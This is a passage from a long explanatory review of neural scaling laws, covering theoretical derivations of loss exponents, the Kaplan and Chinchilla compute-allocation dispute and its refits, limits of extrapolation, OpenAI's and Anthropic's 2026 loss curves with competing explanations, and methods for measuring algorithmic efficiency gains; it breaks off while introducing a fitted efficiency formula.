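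According to *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025), a z of 1.25 would fit compression experiments on large text collections. That value gives exponents of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for model size, which lie between OpenAI's 2020 measurements (0.095 and 0.076) and the higher Chinchilla exponents. The derivation also treats the facts as independent and equally easy to learn, which real skills probably aren't.

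The frequency argument becomes exact in a very simple model. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) study a model that predicts each token from only the previous one and represents tokens by fixed random vectors. They derive how its loss depends on vector width, vocabulary size and the exponent of the word frequencies. The predicted curves closely match experiments on two text collections, though a model with one token of context is much simpler than a transformer.

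### Usable context

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, replaced hypothetical facts with two measurable properties of text. Their derivation has four steps:

1. Context makes the next token more predictable. The entropy of the next token, given the previous n tokens, approaches a final value, and the remaining distance shrinks as n^(-γ).
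2. Tokens that stand far apart have little to do with each other. The strongest correlation between tokens n places apart shrinks as n^(-β).
3. A model can learn to use a correlation only if it stands out from chance. In a dataset of P tokens, chance fluctuations have a size of about 1/√P, so the usable context reaches back about n* = P^(1/(2β)) tokens.
4. If the model predicts almost perfectly from the context it can use, its reducible loss is the entropy that longer context would remove. This is proportional to n* to the power -γ, or P^(-γ/(2β)).

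The data exponent is therefore γ/(2β), with no free parameters. Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and β in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on different amounts of each dataset, and LLaMA-style models on TinyStories.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
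| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Exponent from the first five points of the loss curve (95% interval) | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |

On TinyStories, ten times the data should lengthen the usable context 3.7 times and lower the reducible loss by 35%. The agreement is good for a prediction without free parameters, but it weakens as the fit includes larger datasets. With the first twelve points, the TinyStories interval is 0.149 to 0.175, which barely overlaps the predicted range. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the usable context nears the longest context the model accepts.

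They also measured a separate loss curve for each context length. After they rescaled the axes using γ and β, the curves lined up, as the theory predicts. The LLaMA-style model was a partial exception, because its curves lined up best with a β of 0.6 to 0.7, below the measured value.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ using entropies estimated from the losses of trained models, because there are too many possible contexts to count. This is a weakness, but transformers and other kinds of model gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. Still, the central estimate for WikiText comes from only three points.

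The most important assumption, made in the fourth step, is that a model learns to make good use of nearby context before more data makes distant context usable. If the losses at fixed context lengths fall as P^(-δ), the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). For a GPT-2-style model on TinyStories, δ was larger than γ/(2β) at every context length up to 12 tokens, so the assumption held there. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks and for models that count short phrases. On artificial hierarchical data, convolutional networks can do better than the formula predicts. The experiments reached usable contexts of a few tens of tokens, while leading models accept more than 100,000.

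### A slope that comes from softmax

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For two tokens with scores of 5 and 0, the probabilities are 99.3% and 0.7%. A model therefore needs large scores to make confident predictions. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the power law from how slowly these scores grow.

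Their toy model is a single softmax layer that learns to copy another one. Early in training, its weights turn in the right direction. After that, mainly their size changes, and with it the typical size s of the scores. The exponent follows from three relations:

- The remaining errors are mostly on inputs where the two leading tokens are nearly tied. The share of such inputs is proportional to 1/s, and so is the loss.
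- Gradient training increases s at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/s².
- If s grows at a rate of 1/s², then s³ grows in proportion to time t. The scores grow as t^(1/3), and the loss falls as t^(-1/3).

The derivation assumes confident target predictions, scores that are still far below their targets, enough inputs with near-ties, and training that follows the average gradient. It does not assume a power law in the data. When the targets are less confident, the loss falls much faster. Time is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. It is roughly proportional to the amount of data if the model reads each token once and developers use comparable settings, so the same exponent should apply to data.

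The public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, fit this prediction. Liu and Gore fitted the exponent for four of these models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and got values from 0.31 to 0.37. However, the output scores stopped growing partway through training while the loss kept falling at the same rate, a case the toy derivation doesn't cover. Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the weights were still changing direction.

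Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, later placed the bottleneck in attention, which also has a softmax, used to choose which earlier tokens to draw on. They found that some attention scores in Pythia kept growing at about the one-third power. When they trained a small model to match another model's raw output scores, which bypasses the output softmax, the loss still had a tail with an exponent of about 1/3. They also proved that in an idealised case the exponent is the same for almost any reasonable measure of error, so any softmax in the network could cause it. Because the proposed cause changed within a year while the exponent stayed the same, an exponent near 1/3 is weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

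### Width, depth and compute

The same group has separate arguments for model size. Networks use superposition to store more features than they have dimensions, letting the features' directions overlap. In a model of width m, two random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that when overlap is heavy, the loss also falls as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. If a model represents only the most common features, the loss depends on the frequencies, much as in the theory of Michaud and colleagues. Four families of open models matched the heavy-overlap case.

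*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that most layers make similar small corrections. Adding layers then works like averaging a larger number of noisy measurements, and the loss falls as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. The paper notes that other mechanisms could produce the same curve. It does not explain why the layers behave alike, which *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) tries to do.

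Liu and Gore add the three terms to the irreducible loss E:

L = E + c₁/t^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ

A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12 × m² × ℓ parameters. At the best shape, width and depth grow in proportion, so each grows as the cube root of the parameter count N, and the model-size part of the loss falls as N^(-1/3). The loss then has the same exponent for data and parameters, so the best amounts of both grow with compute C as C^(1/2). The reducible loss falls as C^(-1/6), so halving it takes 8 times the data and 8 times the parameters, or 64 times the compute.

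Liu and Gore find that the Chinchilla runs and a newer family called Farseer agree with this formula. But the Chinchilla runs can't determine the exponent precisely. The published fit implies that halving the reducible loss takes about 100 times the compute, while two reanalyses in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* imply 76 and 49 times. That paper also fitted the data exponent separately for each model size and got values mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. The separate curves had about a sixth of the squared error of a single formula. A better fit is expected because they have many more adjustable numbers, but the spread in exponents is a problem for a theory in which the exponent is always 1/3.

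The theories differ widely on how much data it takes to halve the part of the loss that comes from limited data:

| Basis | Data exponent | Data needed for one halving |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of facts, with z = 1.25 | 0.20 | 32 times |
| Usable context, TinyStories | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Usable context, WikiText | 0.141 | 136 times |
| Softmax | 0.333 | 8 times |
| Chinchilla, published fit | 0.28 | 12 times |
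| Chinchilla, 2024 replication | 0.37 | 6.5 times |

Both Chinchilla fits are closer to the softmax theory's prediction than to the usable-context theory's. Liu and Gore suggest that each theory may be right for a different stage of training. In their account, the data determine the slope early on, while predictions are still vague, and the softmax determines it later.

In the attention paper, Liu and colleagues object that Cagnetta's group left the irreducible loss out of its analysis. The omission makes exponents look too small, because a curve that levels off above zero looks flatter on a logarithmic scale. It would shrink the measured γ and slope of the loss by about the same factor, so the prediction and the experiment could agree even if both were too low.

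### Steps or data

Liu and Gore conclude that the number of training steps, rather than the amount of data, may limit pretraining. In their theory, the loss falls slowly because the gradients shrink, so once a dataset is good and varied enough, more passes over it should keep lowering the loss. They can't test this with the runs they fitted, because steps and new tokens increased together.

Other experiments count against a strong version of the claim. Cagnetta and colleagues gave their models enough parameters and computation that only data limited them, and the loss still depended on the number of tokens. But their datasets were tiny by current standards and may not have been varied enough to meet Liu and Gore's condition. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text for up to four passes worked almost as well as training on new text, but that the benefit of further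 passes eventually fell to zero. Extra training steps can apparently replace only some of the data. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls for a theory of training with repeated passes.

If Liu and Gore are right, a shortage of new text is less of an obstacle than many people fear. Reusing text wouldn't reduce the computation needed for training, since a second pass over a token takes as much as the first.

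### Power laws from random walks

Theories based on frequencies need a power law in the data to derive one in the loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* uses artificial data to test whether that assumption is necessary. A marker moves at random between about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 random links, and a two-layer transformer learns to predict its next position. Most points have a similar number of links, so there are no very common or very rare points as there are with words. The loss still fell as a power law, with an exponent of about 0.75 for data and 1.03 for model size, and power laws fitted the results much better than exponential curves did.

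This result shows that power-law data are not necessary, but the data can still affect the exponent. The same paper trained two-layer transformers on increasingly realistic text, with the same vocabulary and settings.

| Training text | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Each word depends only on the one before | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
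| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Only the text changed, so the differences are evidence against universal exponents, at least in small models. The measured differences are imprecise because the exponents depended on the range of sizes included in the fit.

The random walk also shows that the slope depends on the learner. A program can learn the walk by counting how often each move occurs, and with enough data its reducible loss falls as 1/D. It needs twice the data to halve that loss, while the transformer needs about 2.5 times. The comparison is unfair because the program's designer built in the fact that only the current position matters, which the transformer has to learn. A better method for language might work the same way, by building in something true about text that current models learn slowly.

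The power law in model size may result partly from a failure of training. Small models can often represent a better solution than the one training finds. The paper suggests that the power law might disappear if researchers could find the best training method for each model size.

### Changing the coefficient or the slope

If the exponents are fixed, better methods can lower only the coefficients, which can still save a lot of compute. Liu and Gore cite as an example Muon, a recent optimizer that seems to speed up training by a constant factor without changing the exponent much.

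A steeper slope would be a scale-dependent improvement, one that helps more at larger scale. Suppose a new method raised the exponent from 1/6 to 1/5 and matched the old one at some starting level of compute. With 100 times that compute, the new method would reach a loss that the old one would need about 2.5 times as much compute to match. With a million times the starting compute, the old method would need about 16 times as much.

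The softmax theory suggests ways to get a steeper slope. Liu, Liu and colleagues propose optimizers that are better at turning weights, and models that choose the next token through a hierarchy of categories instead of from the whole vocabulary at once. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore suggest building in more structure so that attention doesn't have to concentrate so sharply. They also consider the possibility that intelligence requires picking a few relevant things out of very many, in which case the shallow slope may be unavoidable.

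If the exponents depend on the data, better data could change the slope. Loss falls faster on TinyStories than on WikiText, but each loss measures how well a model predicts the kind of text it was trained on. Switching to simple stories would give a steeper curve on an easier test, and might produce a worse model of Wikipedia. To show an improvement, researchers have to change the training data while keeping the test text the same.

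Sorscher and colleagues did this in 2022, in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, by discarding training examples that teach a model little. This can work, for example, when a learner has to find an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1 from random numbers labelled "above" or "below". Locating the cut-off to within a millionth takes about a million examples, but only the nearest one on each side matters. For a simple one-layer network, they derived that the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, provided the selection is good and the share kept shrinks as the dataset grows. In their experiments, image classifiers also improved faster than a power law.

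The number of examples in the exponential curve includes only those the learner trains on. Someone still has to collect all million numbers to find the two that matter, so pruning reduces training compute but not data collection. Pruning also requires a reliable way to recognise useful examples. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten methods on ImageNet and found that most worked poorly at that scale. The best methods needed a lot of compute and a label for every image, so the team developed one that needs less compute.

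Results with language have been more modest. In 2023 Marion and colleagues trained language models on 30% of a dataset, selected by perplexity, and got better results than with all of it. This is a useful saving, but it doesn't establish a steeper curve. In 2024 Goyal and colleagues found that the best amount of filtering for models trained on images and captions depends on the compute budget. With a large budget, a model has to repeat a heavily filtered dataset many times, and the repeated examples lose their value, so strict filtering can make results worse.

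### A lower bound that depends on the text

Nearly all of these derivations describe how a certain kind of model learns under certain assumptions, and do not bound what another method could achieve. If the softmax theory is correct, halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute for transformers trained in the usual way, but a different design could need less. The proofs also don't cover real transformers. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics*, rigorous scaling theory so far covers linear regression, random-feature models and shallow networks, but not attention.

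Dębowski proves a lower bound that covers learners of any design. The proof assumes Hilberg's hypothesis, that a text of t tokens contains a fixed amount of randomness per token plus extra information that grows as t^b, with b between 0 and 1. The extra information represents facts that a reader could learn and reuse. Because this information keeps growing, later text always contains some facts absent from the first t tokens, and their amount per token shrinks only as t^(-(1-b)). No learner can predict these facts from the first t tokens, so the data exponent cannot exceed 1-b. A similar argument about storage limits the exponent for model size to (1-b)/b.

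Dębowski also derives Hilberg's hypothesis from Zipf's law, the rule that word frequencies follow a power law, but only for an idealised source in which each token refers to a numbered fact and reveals its content. For real text, the hypothesis is an extrapolation from measurements. The theorem's treatment of computation is also limited. It represents compute by a quantity of information, and Dębowski calls for a more appropriate measure. He adds that nobody seems to have derived the scaling law for compute from the statistics of text.

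Compression experiments put b at about 0.8, which would limit the data exponent to 0.2 and require at least 32 times the data for each halving. Chinchilla's measured exponent of 0.28 is above that limit. If Hilberg's hypothesis is true and the Chinchilla curve continues, b can be at most 0.72. The compression estimate may be too high because a compression program is an imperfect learner, and the regularities it misses count as new information. A better predictor could lower the estimate and weaken the bound.

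## How far a fitted scaling curve can be extended

Developers use scaling laws mainly to forecast the loss of training runs that use thousands of times as much compute as the runs used to fit the curve. Some of these forecasts have been very accurate, but the first widely used scaling law led developers to train their largest models inefficiently for about two years.

### The wrong split between parameters and data

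Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, published that law in 2020 after training transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Their fits also implied how to divide a compute budget C between model size and data. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, so a developer with 100 times the compute should train a model 29 times the size on 3.5 times the data.

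Developers trained very large models on little text for their size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about as many tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of training compute. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and used as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with Gopher's 60%.

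The 2020 curve still predicted GPT-3's loss well, although GPT-3 used about a hundred times more compute than the runs used to fit the curve. The advice about how best to use that compute was wrong. If every run used to fit a curve shares a flaw, the curve can accurately predict the result of the next run with the same flaw, but the fit can't show that a better run was possible.

Hoffmann's team blamed the error in the 2020 result on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step and which developers normally lower towards the end of a run. Two years later, in 2024, Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and corrected its flaws one at a time. They found that the learning rate was not the main problem and identified three others.

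One cause of the discrepancy was the compute used by the output layer, which has a set of parameters for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left these parameters and the matching input table, called embedding parameters, out of their counts because the trends looked cleaner without them. In a network with 8 layers of width 512 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the embedding table has about 26 million parameters and the rest of the network has 25 million. If the total grows tenfold and the network keeps the same proportions, the table's share drops from half to 13%, and the parameter count without the table grows 17.5-fold. Pearce and Song showed in 2024 that counting this way over a range of small models is enough to change Chinchilla's exponent to one close to the 2020 value.

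Another flaw was the length of the warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. The 2020 runs used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for models of every size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with fewer than about 80 million parameters should finish training before that warmup ends. The long warmup therefore made small models appear to need more data than they did, so the need for data appeared to grow more slowly with model size than it does. The last flaw was that the optimizer's settings were not adjusted for each scale. After correcting all three flaws, Porian and colleagues closely matched the Chinchilla result.

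These errors mattered most in the smallest models, but they changed the slope of the whole fitted line, so their effect grows the further the line is extended. For a millionfold increase in compute, the 2020 exponents imply 24,000 times the parameters and 42 times the data, while exponents of 0.5 imply 1,000 times as much of each.

Kaplan's team knew that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. One law predicted the loss for a given amount of compute, and another gave the lowest loss that a given amount of data allowed. Under the team's recommended split of compute between model size and data, the data grew so slowly that the lowest loss it allowed fell only about half as fast as the loss predicted from compute. The two curves crossed at around 10^24 operations, beyond which at least one of the laws had to be wrong, although the team considered this figure uncertain by a factor of ten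 in either direction.

### Three fits and three floors

Chinchilla's own formula also needed correction. Hoffmann's team had published

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

for a model with N parameters that reads D tokens. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues recovered most of the data points from a figure in the Chinchilla paper and fitted the formula again. They got

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.35 + 2085/D^0.37.

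The published formula fit the recovered points poorly, and its error margins were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. A member of the Chinchilla team traced the problem to a fitting program that stopped before finding the best values. For Gopher's compute, the published formula implies a model with 40 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, while the refit implies 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to what DeepMind trained. Hoffmann's team had based Chinchilla's design mostly on two other methods, which the error did not affect.

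The table extends both formulas, each with its own best split between parameters and tokens. It also extends the 2020 curve, which has no irreducible loss.

| Training compute (FLOP) | 2020 curve (E = 0) | Chinchilla, published (E = 1.69) | Chinchilla, refitted (E = 1.82) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.96 | 2.92 | 2.93 |
| 10^21 | 2.35 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| 10^24 | 1.66 | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| 10^26 | 1.32 | 1.79 | 1.88 |
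| 10^28 | 1.05 | 1.74 | 1.84 |

Most of the runs used to determine Chinchilla's split took between about 10^19 and 10^21 operations. In that range, the losses predicted by the two Chinchilla formulas differ by about 0.01. At 10^28 operations they differ by 0.10, and beyond about 3 × 10^25 the published formula predicts losses below the minimum the refit allows. A developer who has reached 10^26 operations could lower the loss by at most another 0.10 according to the published formula, or 0.06 according to the refit.

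The 2020 curve was fitted to a different collection of text with different tokens, so its close match in the first two rows is partly luck. Its later values show how much the extrapolation depends on the irreducible loss, E. When the loss is far above E, a small error in E has little effect on the fit because a slightly different exponent can make up for it. Runs with a loss close to E would determine it best, but they are too expensive to have been done by the time the forecast is needed.

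### Bends

Even a curve that fits well can bend at larger scales. In 2022 Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula that joins several power laws end to end, and it described a wide range of published results better than a single power law. But locating a bend with this formula requires measurements near it. If the bend is sharp, runs far below it contain almost no information about where it is. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs of a gentle bend in their own data. At their highest compute budgets, the best model size grew slightly more slowly than their fitted line predicted, so extending the line may still give models that are too large.

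Some theories in the previous section also imply that the curve bends. For example, Liu and Gore expect that past some point the softmax, rather than the data, determines the slope, which would bend the curve there.

Forecasts work best when only the scale changes. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had used smaller models, trained by the same method as GPT-4 with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code. The fitted formula included an irreducible loss. Researchers who trained 104 smaller models have also predicted the loss of two larger runs from experiments that took 300 times less compute. These results are good evidence that a curve can be extended by a few orders of magnitude when the method is fixed. They don't help much to predict the best loss anyone will reach next year, because that also depends on what researchers discover.

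### Benchmark scores

Test scores are harder to forecast than loss. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, but it could not predict every ability. On Hindsight Neglect, a test which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, models had done worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. In 2025 Lourie and colleagues reviewed published results on many tasks and found that a simple relation between pretraining loss and test scores held in only 39% of cases.

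Test scores can be hard to extrapolate because they can stay flat for a long time before rising. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of the same text. Models with the same loss got similar scores, whatever their size. On some tests, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, all models scored at chance until their loss fell below about 2.2, and then the scores rose. A forecaster who had seen only models with higher losses could not have told from their flat scores where the rise would begin, or whether there would be one.

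Average scores over many tests are easier to predict because the jumps on individual tests come at different points and combine into a smoother curve. But a developer can't tell from an average which particular abilities a model will have. Du and colleagues' findings also apply only to models that share the same training text, tokenization and design and haven't been trained with reinforcement learning.

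### OpenAI's losses by date

The losses that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026 form a different kind of curve, since they come from 13 models with different methods, sizes and data. OpenAI measured them all on one fixed set of its own code, which the models had not trained on. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest models. These values are much lower than Chinchilla's because code is more predictable than ordinary text, so the two sets of losses can't be compared.

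Cotra and Denain, of the research organisation METR, fitted two lines to these losses. The loss falls by 0.022 a year on the first line and by 0.156 a year on the second, about seven times as fast, and the lines meet in February 2026. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model that also appears on the chart. The ratio of about seven depends on how they drew the lines, and METR gives a range of four to ten in a later update, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

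The slower line describes the period before 2026 poorly, because its 0.022 averages one large drop and a long plateau. Most of the fall in loss in that period came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Mowshowitz points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

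That plateau could easily have looked like a limit. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end because the supply of text was not growing. OpenAI's base models barely improved for another year, then improved faster than at any time since GPT-4. No theorem guaranteed that the plateau would last, and none guarantees that the faster trend will. An unproven trend can give way to faster progress as well as to the slowdown people usually worry about, and a plan that relies on slow progress fails if progress speeds up.

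The fast line can't be extended for long either. Starting from 0.76, it would reach zero in less than five years, which is impossible for text with any randomness in it. It would reach 0.69 in about five months, whereas the slow line would take more than three years.

The range around a loss of 0.69 matters because OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, overfeed.news reports. OpenAI also says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. This connection was visible only afterwards. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki himself acknowledges that loss is far removed from tests that could guide decisions.

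### How large was the improvement?

A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 could be a modest or an enormous advance, depending on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, which nobody knows. The table shows the factor by which compute would have to grow to produce the same fall with unchanged methods, assuming that the reducible loss falls with compute C as C^(-0.15), as in the published Chinchilla fit. Efficiency gains count towards this factor, so tripling both compute and efficiency gives a factor of nine.

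| Assumed irreducible loss | Factor for the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 | Further factor to reach 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 18 | 8 |
| 0.65 | 240 | 850 |

The exponent for OpenAI's code may be quite different from 0.15, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show why the same chart can support very different accounts of 2026. Ordinary progress can explain the fall if the floor is at 0.30, but not if it is at 0.65, in which case the next step will also be much harder than the last.

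### Explanations for the break

Faster research is one possible cause, since better methods may arrive sooner if AI systems now do a growing share of the research. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks gains in compute efficiency account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. But Pachocki writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests he doesn't think the 2026 losses already reflect one.

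*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a less dramatic account. gw argues that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In about March 2026, close to METR's break, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a new model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its problems with large runs, it could apply all that research together, along with computers it had acquired in the meantime but had not been able to use well for pretraining. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have left time for a few larger runs, possibly overlapping, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months.

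This explanation needs no change in the underlying pace of research. If efficiency triples every year, two years of saved-up improvements raise it ninefold. With a floor of 0.50, doubling the compute would then explain the whole fall in the table. With a floor of 0.65, OpenAI would have needed about 27 times the compute, or a faster pace of research. gw calls this account the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, without claiming that it is definitely true. That seems fair, because it relies on events that were already known. The chart can't confirm it, though, because OpenAI has not said how much compute each model took.

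A delayed improvement also affects how to extend the line. If the loss fell quickly because of a backlog, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used the backlog up. If it came from a lasting speedup in research, it could continue until the loss nears the floor. The few points since February 2026 fit both explanations.

The choice of test text could exaggerate the break. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has objected that OpenAI measured loss on code, and that recent models have trained with more emphasis on code. A model trained this way could improve on this test without becoming much better at predicting other text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence against this. He measured the losses of the base models of 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended.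 The losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and using one instead of another made little difference to his results. But he didn't test OpenAI's models, and he found that single datasets sometimes agreed less well than mixtures of three.

Differences in how models divide text into tokens can also distort the chart. Suppose a program has a total loss of 300. If one model divides it into 333 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. A model with a larger vocabulary might need only 300 tokens, for a loss per token of 1.00, although both models predict the program equally well. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Without a correction, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse relative to GPT-4 than they really were. The change of tokenizer would then account for some of the plateau, but the fall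 in 2026 would remain unless OpenAI had changed its tokenizer again.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan, who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December 2026. If the whole industry had sped up in early 2026, for example because every company had begun to use AI agents for research, Anthropic's loss should show a similar break. According to Techkoll, METR's view is that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. OpenAI's change may look clearer partly because its loss was fairly flat in earlier years, while Anthropic's kept falling.

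This somewhat favours gw's account. A company that had kept improving its base models would have had no backlog to release, so its curve should bend less. But Anthropic's curve may bend too, so a common cause remains possible. METR warns that the two companies used different datasets, so their losses can't be compared directly. A fall of 0.1 in loss on predictable text may be a much greater achievement than the same fall on text with more room for improvement. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily solve this problem by building a shared dataset.

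### Why capability indices show no matching break

If better base models make better products, the break should also appear in tests of ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's own index, the MCI. According to METR, neither index shows a break when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly.

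The ECI's growth had sped up earlier. Epoch AI finds that abilities began to improve faster around when reasoning models arrived, though it can't separate the effects of several changes from the same few months, such as more reinforcement learning and more computation spent on each answer. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist breaks the index down by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later, may have caused both increases.

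In that case, the abilities of OpenAI's models improved faster while their loss plateaued. In a research note on 5 December 2026, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested that models differ both in how well the base model predicts text and in how effectively the finished model uses a long output. A model that makes good use of 10,000 tokens of reasoning can solve problems that it could not solve in ten tokens, even if its loss is the same. Neither index limits how much a model writes, so both can rise when only the second ability improves. According to Techkoll, METR describes such notes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, and this one presents the idea only as a possible explanation.

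The OpenAI models from GPT-4o to o3 fit this account, since they gained 22 points on Anthropic's index with almost no change in loss. The open-weight models Ivanov studied fit it too. He modeled their ECI scores as a function of base-model loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half that pace would have been possible without any improvement in loss.

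The explanation needs a further assumption to account for 2026, when the indices kept to their old trend. If better prediction had added to the indices while the gains from longer outputs continued at the same rate, the indices should have risen faster. The gains from longer outputs may have slowed at about the time the loss began to fall. A company might cause this by moving researchers and computers from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but there is no published evidence that OpenAI did so. Or the lower losses may not yet have had their full effect, because developers need time to adapt later stages of training to a better base model.

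Tests that limit a model's resources could help settle the question. Epoch AI found that progress on one index, based on WeirdML, did not speed up when reasoning models arrived. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. If METR's explanation is right, tests that also limit the length of the output should show little improvement in OpenAI's models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and a clear break in 2026.

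## How large efficiency gains have been and where they came from

When loss falls from one year to the next, developers have usually both used more compute and used it more efficiently, so researchers have to separate the two effects to measure efficiency gains. Most estimates put the gain at several-fold a year, but with very wide uncertainty intervals. Much of the measured gain may also come from applying a few old inventions at ever larger scale.

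### Following the least compute

The simplest way to measure efficiency gains is to choose a score and track the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI did this for image classification in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). By 2019, matching AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute, so efficiency had grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

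This method needs no formula relating compute to performance, but the result depends heavily on which score is chosen as the target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) compared several accuracy levels. The compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, which is a reduction by a factor of 2.9 per year. The compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every 0.67 months, which would be a factor of about 250,000 per year.

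Epoch AI describes a similar case. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year. Such figures arise because researchers have very few models near a difficult score to fit a trend to, and two of those models can differ in training compute for reasons unrelated to their release dates.

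The measured gain also depends on which developers are counted. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tracked the least compute needed to score 15%, after correcting for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. This minimum fell about 50-fold in roughly two years among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold with small developers included.

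### Fitting a statistical model

The alternative is to fit a formula to many models at once. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla formula and let parameters and data become more effective over time:

L = E + A/(N × e^(gt))^α + B/(D × e^(ht))^β

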